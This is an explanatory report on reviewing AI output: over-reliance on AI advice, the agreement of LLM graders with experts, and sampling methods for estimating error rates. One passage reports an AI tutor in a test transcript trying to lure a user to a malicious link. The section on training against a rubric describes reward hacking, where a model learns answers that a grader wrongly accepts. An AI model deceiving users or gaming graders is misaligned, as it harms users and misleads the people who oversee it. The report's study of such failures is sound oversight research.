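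Other displays did no better. People still over-relied on the AI when they saw its confidence next to its reasoning and verdicts, and when they saw a verdict and confidence score without evidence. A "debate" version, which showed one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided over-reliance but also didn't help when the AI was right, perhaps because people ignored the long text.

Warnings and a bonus didn't solve the problem. People saw on-screen warnings in several places that the AI could mislead them. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

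Help also takes time to read. In a follow-up experiment that provided evidence, people judged about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first experiment, which provided no help. Some of that slowdown must come from the follow-up's harder sentences. If experts slowed down as much, a panel that reviews 500 answers a week would review only about 290.

The follow-up also produced the study's best result. With evidence, the majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. But the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, so some had already practised.

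A later round suggests that practice accounts for part of the gain. By then, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI with a majority of unaided people gave 90.3%, and adding evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

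Practised crowd workers are not lawyers or doctors, but a trained panel is probably more like them than like beginners. The people running a panel should therefore expect less benefit from AI-selected evidence than they might infer from the 91.3% figure, and should be more careful about showing reviewers the AI's verdicts.

### Why a broader test found almost no gain

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same idea on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included long stories, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, answered each item 20 times, and three to five crowd workers answered it independently. Xu and colleagues left one source out of the combined test because the AI had already scored 98.3% on it.

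On 952 items not used to set the rules, the AI scored 68.9% and the human majority vote scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, more than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect such an effect reliably.

There was also less to gain, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even always choosing the better of the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy.

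| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is this sentence accurate? | Many kinds of question |
| AI's lead over the majority of people | 7.1 points | 19.0 points |
| People's accuracy on low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI's accuracy on low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Cases used to measure the gain | The same ones used to set the threshold | New ones |

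The main difference is that people in the second study did no better than the AI on the cases where it was least confident. Confidence was also a worse guide for some tasks. On the deception transcripts, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

The question format probably contributed as well. When a verdict can only be "accurate" or "inaccurate", anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right, but on an open question a person can disagree with a wrong AI and still be wrong.

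Both studies used crowd workers, so neither shows what a panel of experts would gain. Xu and colleagues say that experts could change the results considerably, especially on the science questions. A chemist might well correct the AI on a chemistry problem where a crowd worker could only guess.

A larger study suggests that even when people have more to contribute, it is hard to know when to use their verdicts. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 crowd workers to judge 3,957 items, for example by deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The workers' majority verdict was correct on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was correct on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so choosing the correct verdict every time the two differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

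Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each setup afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Pairing a model with people still had higher potential accuracy than pairing it with a second model. On the test items, perfect choices between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been 74.9% accurate, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for perfect choices between either model and people.

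### When average accuracy hides over-reliance

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistant. One showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short explanation. The other split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first assistant and 64.5% with the second. But on the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Gains on the questions the AI got right offset this loss in the average. Shi and colleagues caution that this was not a randomised comparison. Still, a service that tracks only its reviewers' average accuracy could easily miss such a change, even though reviewers are there to correct the AI's errors.

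Xu and colleagues also report over-reliance, but their evidence is weaker. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Their accuracy on those items rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of them would probably have been wrong without help, so the 61% figure doesn't show that the AI made them less accurate.

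An assistant can also lead people to answer the wrong questions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, send people the ones it was unsure of, and combine the answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour. The method got all 17 deception items in the test wrong. A contract assistant that turns each sentence of a summary into a question would miss omissions in the same way.

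### Experts defer too

The best evidence on experts comes from a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could then change their own.

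Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues use two measures to separate good reliance from bad:

uptake of good advice = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice = 110 ÷ 171 = 64%

resistance to bad advice = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice = 31 ÷ 48 = 65%

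Ideally both would be 100%. A reviewer who always deferred would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so these physicians were using their own judgment. But whether they resisted the AI's wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Even so, this result qualifies the finding that evidence is safe to show. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only group saw quotations without a verdict, whereas the physicians saw an answer with citations offered to support it, and citations presented that way work partly as an argument for the answer.

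The physicians also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but they still abandoned some right answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar result with medical experts reading tissue images. The experts estimated a percentage, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after right advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

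### When the model knows more than the expert

Reviewers can improve an answer only if they know, or can find out, something that the model got wrong. OpenAI tested this in HealthBench by having physicians edit its models' answers to health questions. The physicians could improve answers from the September 2024 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. With the April 2025 models, OpenAI found that physicians' edits no longer raised the score.

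That finding doesn't show that physicians had stopped catching dangerous mistakes. Much of the HealthBench score depends on completeness, so a physician who deletes one harmful sentence and some useful detail could make the answer much safer without changing its score. The Decoder also notes that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies, so the test may favour the models.

Models also score higher than physicians in later comparisons, but most of these test whether physicians can write better answers than the model, not whether they can correct its answers. Physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. The Decoder reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above those that other physicians had written with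 unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel also found fewer missed warning signs and referrals in the model's answers. OpenAI ran both evaluations on its own models.

Randomised trials have had more mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about patients' care, had a similar result, and the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer.

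The dermatology study's published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. The AI was Llama 4 Scout, an old open model, so the gap may well be larger today. But in the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, physicians were right 48 times at first and only 31 times with its help. If they had kept those 48 right answers and accepted all of the AI's correct ones, accuracy would have been 94%.

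Experts can therefore still be useful when the model is better on average, but a service shouldn't ask them to rewrite every answer. It should instead ask them whether the answer contains a serious error, and require a source or a specific reason for each objection. For example, a lawyer who objects to the claim that "email is enough" can point to the clause on registered post. The service can also test whether edits help by having another expert compare a sample of answers before and after editing, without knowing which is which.

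If experts can't judge an answer even with every source and plenty of time, the service needs another way to test it, such as a calculation or a later outcome.

### Rules for the review screen

The evidence suggests a fairly simple design, although nobody has tested all of it together on a panel of experts.

**Reviewers should record a first judgement before they see any AI advice.** Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance on AI. The two medical studies show that this step doesn't prevent over-reliance. The first judgement is still worth recording, because without it nobody can tell whether the advice corrected or misled the reviewer.

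Telling a reviewer that software flagged an answer is a form of advice, even without a suggested verdict, because it hints that something is wrong. If the service labels every flagged answer, unlabelled answers also look safe. The service should therefore mix flagged and random answers in one queue and hide the flags, scores and confidence levels until the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

**Reviewers should see evidence before verdicts.** For the contract answer that says email notice is enough, the screen could show clauses 12 and 21 in full next to the answer. It should leave out the label "contradicted" and any explanation. The software should look for passages that might count for or against the answer, not just repeat the answer's own citations. The reviewer also needs the whole contract, because the software may have missed clause 21.

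Withholding the AI's verdicts altogether would waste useful information, since the AI's answers helped the dermatologists correct far more mistakes than they caused. A good compromise is to bring in a second expert when the reviewer passes an answer but the automated grader reports a serious error, or the reverse. The second expert can examine both verdicts and their reasons without knowing which came from software. This uses more expert time, so the service may want to limit it to errors that could cause great harm.

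**Planting wrong advice can measure over-reliance.** Some of the hidden anchor answers with known serious errors also need an AI assistant's false assurance that they are sound. A reviewer judges the answer, sees the assurance, and then makes a final decision. The closest precedent among the medical studies is by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*. Deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's advice did not remove the effect.

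The false advice must be believable. Clause 12 of the contract asks only for "written notice", so an assistant could quote it to support the claim that email is enough. Citations mattered a lot to the dermatologists, so wrong advice without a quotation would probably make reviewers look more resistant than they are. Some good answers should also carry false warnings, or a reviewer could do well by rejecting everything. The secrecy rules for other anchors apply here too.

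In the running example, the panel sees 250 anchors in ten weeks. Suppose 50 of them carry false assurances and reviewers catch 40 of those errors in their first judgement. If they keep 32 of those 40 judgements after seeing the advice, their resistance to bad advice is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 90%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem across the panel, but not to compare individual reviewers.

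The service should repeat the test every few months and whenever it changes the assistant. It should also give reviewers some anchors without AI-selected evidence. If they catch just as many errors on those anchors, the assistant is taking up their time without helping them catch more.

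## Checking automated graders against experts

The panel reviews 500 answers a week, leaving 9,500 that no expert reads. An automated grader can apply the rubric to all of them, but its scores are only useful if the service knows how often an expert would agree with them.

### What the grader does

Software typically sends a language model the client's question, the contract, the answer and one criterion, such as "says that notice must go by registered post". The model returns "met", "not met" or "cannot assess", with a one-sentence explanation. Ordinary code then adds up the points and applies the rule on serious errors. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present free software that works this way. They warn that a model may produce its explanation after the fact, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

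Grading a week's 10,000 answers on 12 criteria takes 120,000 calls to the model. Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 110,571 calls, which cost about $460. A contract service would pay more because every call includes the contract, but still only a tiny fraction of the cost of expert review.

### Testing a grader before use

Before the service relies on a grader, two experts should independently score about 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. Nobody should have used these answers to refine the grader's instructions or as worked examples. Many of them (say, 50) should contain a known serious error, as in the pilot of the rubric.

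The analyst then calculates agreement separately for each criterion, because a grader can agree well with experts overall and still be nearly useless on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. The model chose the right label 81% of the time but recognised only 14% of the overlong answers.

Serious errors need their own results for the same reason. A grader that never reports one agrees with the experts on 98% of randomly drawn answers. Suppose instead that the grader catches 42 of the 50 serious errors in the test and raises a false alarm on 9 of the 150 other answers. If it performs equally well on a normal week's output, the results are:

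| | Test set | Normal week |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 10,000 |
| Serious errors | 50 | 200 |
| Serious errors caught | 42 | 168 |
| False alarms | 9 | 588 |
| Share of reported errors that are real | 82% | 22% |

The grader's sensitivity is 84% in both columns (95% confidence interval: 71% to 92%), but most of its reports in a normal week are wrong. It would also put the share of answers with a serious error at 7.6% instead of 2%. An analyst can correct this overestimate statistically, as the next section explains.

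The agreement rate between the two experts is a fair benchmark for the grader only if the grader's agreement is measured the same way. If each expert is right on 90% of yes/no verdicts and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A grader that matches the settled verdicts 85% of the time then seems to beat the experts, although it makes 50% more mistakes than either of them. The analyst should measure how often the grader agrees with each expert, and compare that with how often the experts agree with each other on the same answers.

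### How close graders come to experts

The best-known result comes from HealthBench, where Arora and colleagues used GPT-4.1, now an old model, as the grader. It reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts, which was within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that always chose "met" would score only about 0.44, even though about 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met".

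The result covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Matching physicians is also a modest standard, since they often disagreed with one another.

A more recent study, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives results by type of criterion. Its test was built from the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Three clinical experts independently applied the rubrics to 108 answers from 12 cases, which produced 6,075 comparisons with the automated grader.

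| What the criteria test | Grader agreed with an expert | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Use of the evidence | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Assessment of the patient's condition | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Unsupported claims and safety | About 89% | About 97% |
| All criteria | 80.1% | 84.0% |

(The figures for unsupported claims and safety are estimates from the published averages. They assume that the 12 cases had the same mix of criteria as the whole test.)

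Zhang and colleagues describe the grader's overall agreement as approaching that of the clinicians. It nearly matches theirs on the first three types of criteria, so almost all of the four-point gap comes from the criteria on unsupported claims and safety. On those, the grader's verdict differed from an expert's about 11% of the time, while two experts differed about 3% of the time. A service should therefore be cautious about letting the grader take over those criteria, even if overall agreement is high. The result comes from 12 cases of one type of cancer.

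Some graders give a score on a scale instead of yes/no verdicts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five models on four sets of expert-scored texts. They measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. With the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1 was off by:

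- 3.8% on records of AI agents trying to order DNA
- 9.8% on replies to harmful requests
- 12.0% on long biology answers
- 13.4% on school essays.

On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, 13.4% is well over half a point. The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, compares the graders with weaker automated ones, so it doesn't measure how close they come to experts.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special training in the subject. It was more accurate than three administrative assistants on the essays. On the biology answers, its lead over three research assistants could be due to chance. Grading with it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. These results support using an automated grader in place of non-experts, but a law firm needs to know how the grader compares with its lawyers.

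### A judgment that graders get wrong

With most of these rubrics, graders check whether an answer contains something or rate how well it fits a written description. They do much worse when they have to judge which of two plausible ideas is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

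With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost all the scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests, so a model's overall ability is weak evidence that it can grade a particular kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

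The researchers also found the task hard, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also dropped pairs with similar scores. The researchers' lead over the models therefore applies to the clearer cases. A reader of *TASTE* calculated in a comment on the online forum LessWrong that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that the models got too little effort as well. More time might improve the judgments of both.

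In contract work, an automated grader is suited to checking whether an answer states the notice deadline, but probably not whether it recommends the better negotiating strategy. Lawyers should keep judging the strategy until a test on the service's own answers shows that a grader can do it.

### Similar correlations, different strictness

Many studies report only how well a grader's scores correlate with people's. The audit by Sunkavalli shows how much this can leave out. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam three times, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

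| Grader | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the twelve models and was also the third strictest. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they may be too generous or too harsh, but that doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the models. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed by only about 1% of the scale on average, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

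Strictness matters most when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how strict the model was, and corrected its other scores by that amount. Wrong fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

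A grader's strictness can depend on the quality of the answer. On two of four sets of English essays, graders were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A service should therefore measure strictness separately for good and poor answers, because a grader that is too generous to poor ones may look accurate on average.

Averaging several scores from the same model doesn't solve any of these problems. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two calls were enough to make a model's scores fairly repeatable. But if a model marks 189 points too low, averaging three of its scores gives a steadier result that is still about 189 points too low. Rao and Callison-Burch also found little benefit from repeated calls. Taking a vote among several calls raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's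 by 2 to 4 points.

### When the model behind the grader changes

Providers regularly replace the models that graders run on. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed every time:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
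| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction isn't predictable, even within one model family. A service that moved its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 could conclude that its answers had become much worse when they hadn't changed.

Re-scoring anchor answers reveals such a shift. Both versions score the same answers, and the analyst tests whether the average change differs from zero. In simulations with Sunkavalli's data, 20 anchor essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. These tests were exploratory and concern essays only, but a standard formula gives the number for other material. For about an 80% chance of detecting a shift:

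anchors needed ≈ 8 × (spread of the changes ÷ smallest shift that matters)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the changes in individual answers' scores. If the spread is 10 percentage points, the service needs about 90 anchors to detect a shift of 3 points.

Verdicts on serious errors need a separate check, because a grader's average score can stay the same while it starts missing serious errors. Twenty anchors with a serious error are too few. If the new version of the grader misses five errors the old one caught, and catches none the old one missed, the difference is still just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. At least 50 such anchors would be better.

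The service should use a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one. That only delays the problem, since providers also withdraw models. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the audit. It makes sense to test a replacement while the old version still works, and to keep the two versions' scores separate until the service has compared them on the anchors.

### Making verdicts more consistent

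Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine three remedies:

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist once. Software then locks the text, so that every answer faces exactly the same wording.
2. The grader quotes evidence for its verdicts, and software checks that the quotations appear in the answer.
3. A statistical step adjusts the results to the human scale, using 200 human-scored examples.

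On one set of student essays, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, reached a weighted kappa of 0.458 when it just applied the rubric and gave a score. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The adjustment in the third step raised this to 0.541 on its own, and all three steps together raised it to 0.708, so the adjustment alone explains about a third of the gain.

Hong and colleagues also removed one remedy at a time, and agreement fell in every case on all four of their datasets. Most of the drops were small compared with their margins of error. The clearest drop was on texts generated from structured data, where leaving out the last part of the adjustment to the human scale cut the weighted kappa from 0.614 to 0.504.

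An automated grader can support some verdicts with quotations. For a verdict that an answer gives the notice deadline, it can quote the date. For a verdict that a statement is false, it can quote the statement and the clause that contradicts it. It can't quote something that is missing, so experts should check a larger share of the verdicts about omissions.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a grader score each criterion in a separate call. When a grader scores everything at once, a good impression on one criterion can raise its scores on the others, which researchers call a halo effect. Separate calls roughly halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test of six cheap models. Dev and colleagues measured the error in the total score. In their tests, separate calls seemed to help the smaller models on the biology answers, but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, and made all five models less accurate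 on the DNA records. Having a model break a general rubric into its own smaller criteria was worse still. On the replies to harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%.

A service that needs to know which criteria an answer failed should start with a separate grader call for each criterion, especially for serious errors. It should then use its own test answers to compare these calls with a single call that grades all the criteria, since the single call is cheaper and may be just as accurate.

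### Graders that favour related models or longer answers

Rao and Callison-Burch cite two 2024 studies on graders' preference for their own output. The simplest test of such a preference uses expert scores for answers from two models:

favouritism = (grader's score − experts' score, for the related model) − (grader's score − experts' score, for the other model)

Suppose the grader gives answers from its own family 74% and experts give them 70%, while the grader gives another model's answers 66% and experts give them 68%. The grader scores its own family 4 points higher than experts do and the other model 2 points lower, so its favouritism is 4 − (−2), or 6 percentage points.

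Without expert scores, it is hard to tell favouritism from a real difference in quality. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports by AI agents from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Flash put Google's agent ahead by 3.9 points, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 put it ahead by 7.2. Gemini gave both agents higher scores than Claude did, but showed no sign of favouring Google's.

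A grader from another developer is still a sensible choice, because a model that overlooked clause 21 when it wrote the contract answer may overlook it again when grading. The choice of grader can change the results considerably. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of safety tests that include images, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label 77% of the time, below the predicted minimum of 85%.

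A service can use such disagreements to select answers for expert review. Letting several graders vote is less promising. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a vote among models from three families was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the three alone.

A grader's bias toward longer answers is easier to test for. To separate it from any such bias in the rubric, a team can add accurate but useless text to 50 answers and have the grader score both versions. If a criterion changes from "not met" to "met", the grader has rewarded padding. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their software doesn't correct for this bias.

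### Training a model against its own rubric

Developers can also use a grader's scores to train the model that writes the answers. The model then learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers the grader wrongly accepts, a problem known as reward hacking. If the grader accepts "follow the notice requirements in your contract" as an explanation of how to deliver notice, training will make that empty sentence more common, and the rubric score will rise even though clients still send their notices by email.

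Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to follow instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. On 81 prompts not used in training, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4 mini graded new answers to the same prompts, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039 and could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement was in style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. The difference between the two gains is too small to prove that the model had learned to score well with one particular grader. No experts scored the answers, so the true gain is unknown.

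The same thing can happen without any training, because engineers who rewrite a model's instructions until its score rises are also optimising for the grader. In another experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, a model used a grader's feedback to rewrite the instructions for an AI that reviews scientific papers. Gemini 3 Flash, which had given the feedback, scored the resulting reviews at 0.85 and reviews written under an expert's instructions at 0.82. GPT-5.4 mini reversed the order, scoring the first set at 0.74 and the expert's set at 0.78. The experiment used only ten papers, so neither ranking is certain, but a team that saw only the first grader's scores might have discarded the expert's instructions.

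A service that trains or tunes its model this way needs a measure that plays no part in the process. It can keep part of the rubric out of training, use a different grader for the final test, and have experts score new answers without seeing either grader's verdicts. The anchor answers must also stay out of training, or the model may learn them. If the grader's scores keep rising while the experts' scores stay flat, the model is learning to raise its scores without giving better answers, and further training should wait until the panel has found and fixed the criteria responsible. The service must also revalidate the grader on answers from the newly trained model, because the earlier test used answers from a model that had not yet learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

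## Estimating the error rate from a targeted sample

Suppose the contract service follows the mixed plan from earlier. In one week, its experts review a random 400 of the 1,500 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 8,500 unflagged ones. They find 43 serious errors, all among the flagged answers. Dividing 43 by 500 gives an error rate of 8.6%, more than four times the true rate of 2%.

The raw rate is too high because flagged answers make up 80% of the reviewed answers but only 15% of the week's output. The raw rate also depends on how the service divides its reviews between flagged and unflagged answers. If the experts had read 250 answers from each group, they would have found about 28 errors, and the raw rate for the same week would have been 5.6%.

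*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) has a real example, from translations of Pali texts into English. Its sample of 3,000 items deliberately included extra high-risk ones, and 207 of them (6.9%) contained a major error. The 500 riskiest items accounted for 140 of the 207. The paper therefore warns that 6.9% is not an estimate for the whole collection. (A panel of language models, not experts, labelled the errors.)

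### Weighting each answer by its chance of review

The remedy is to scale each group's result up to the size of the group:

flagged: 43 ÷ 400 × 1,500 = 161 errors

unflagged: 0 ÷ 100 × 8,500 = 0 errors

The estimated total is 161 errors, or 1.6% of the week's answers. This is much closer to the truth but still too low, because the unflagged group contains 40 errors and the experts happened to see none of them, as they would in most weeks.

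The same method works with any number of groups, as long as the service knows each answer's *inclusion probability*, the chance that it would go to an expert:

estimated errors = sum of (1 ÷ inclusion probability) over all reviewed answers with a serious error

estimated error rate = estimated errors ÷ all answers

Inverse-probability weighting divides each error found by the answer's chance of being reviewed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. A flagged answer had a 400 in 1,500 chance of review, so each error among those answers counts as 3.75 errors. An unflagged answer had a 1 in 85 chance, so an error there would count as 85. An answer that a mandatory rule always sends to an expert counts once. If an answer can reach an expert by two routes, its probability of review must include both. For example,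 independent chances of 20% and 1% combine to 1 − 0.80 × 0.99, or 20.8%.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. A single error in the unflagged sample would have raised it from 161 to 246. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a different setting, where researchers deliberately make a model fail more often and then weight the failures to estimate how often the model of interest fails. That estimate varies widely when a few failures account for most of the total weight, and it misses failures that the altered model rarely produces.

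The service can choose how much of this variation to accept. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true number of errors.

| How the service splits 500 reviews | Serious errors caught, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the whole week's output | 10 | 63 errors |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 43 | 63 errors |
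| 200 flagged, 300 unflagged | 23 | 47 errors |

The mixed plan measures the error rate about as precisely as a purely random sample and catches four times as many errors. Moving another 200 reviews to unflagged answers improves the estimate by a quarter but lets about 20 more errors reach clients each week.

### What a clean sample can hide

If reviewers check n randomly chosen unflagged answers and find no errors, the *rule of three* puts the highest plausible error rate among unflagged answers at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule works because, if the true rate is p, the chance that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p reaches 3. For 100 clean answers the limit is about 3%, so the other 8,400 may still contain errors.

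For the service, 3 ÷ 100 is 3%, and 3% of 8,500 is 255. The unflagged answers could therefore contain about 255 serious errors, more than the 161 the experts estimated for the flagged ones. That estimate has a 95% range of about 120 to 210. Adding the limits for the two groups gives a total of 120 to 465 errors, or 1.2% to 4.7% of all answers. The upper figure is cautious, since both groups are unlikely to be at their upper limits in the same week.

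If experts had read 300 unflagged answers and found no errors, the limit would drop to 1%, or about 85 errors. The service can get those 300 reviews by combining three weeks of results, provided neither the model nor the screen changed over that period. The limit then applies to the average of the three weeks.

However, if the unflagged answers contain 40 errors, 300 reviews would probably find at least one, with only about a 24% chance of finding none. If they found exactly one, the estimate for that group would be 28 errors, with an upper limit of about 130. This result would be much better evidence than a clean sample of 100, even though it looks worse.

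### Why the top of the queue cannot stand for the rest

The service could have reviewed the 500 answers with the highest screening scores and caught 100 errors instead of 43. But every other answer would then have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting could not correct for leaving them out. Applying the 20% error rate of those 500 to all 1,500 flagged answers would give 300 errors instead of 160, and the sample would provide no estimate for the unflagged answers.

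Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a general version of this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Labeling only selected items, however many, can't put a useful limit on the number of relevant items the selection missed. To show that fewer than m relevant items remain among N₀ excluded ones, an audit must label on the order of N₀ ÷ m excluded items, even if it adapts as it goes and also labels every selected item.

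By the rule of three, ruling out 85 missed errors among 8,500 unflagged answers takes about 300 reviews that find no errors, and ruling out 40 takes about 600. Choosing the flagged answers better does not reduce these numbers.

A service that wants to keep reviewing the top 500 can add a random sample of the other 9,500. Those contain the remaining 100 errors, so a sample of 100 would find about one. Each sampled output represents 95, so that one error counts as 95, and adding the 100 errors from the top group gives an estimate of 195. This method is right on average, but its standard error is about 97, so the service would need to combine several weeks of samples to get a more precise estimate.

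Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the service to finalize the selection rule and the audit procedure before anyone sees the audit's labels. Suppose the unflagged sample contains one error, and an engineer adjusts the screen to flag answers like it. Tested on the same 100 answers, the screen now seems to miss nothing, but only because the engineer fitted it to them, so the service needs a new sample to audit the new screen.

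### The elusion test

The elusion test that lawyers use on discarded documents works in the same way as the service's random reviews of unflagged answers. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates how common relevant documents are among all those that the search discarded, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic discovery, notes that the test is especially useful when relevant documents are rare, because measuring recall from a random sample of the whole collection then takes too many reviews. (Recall is the lawyers' word for sensitivity.)

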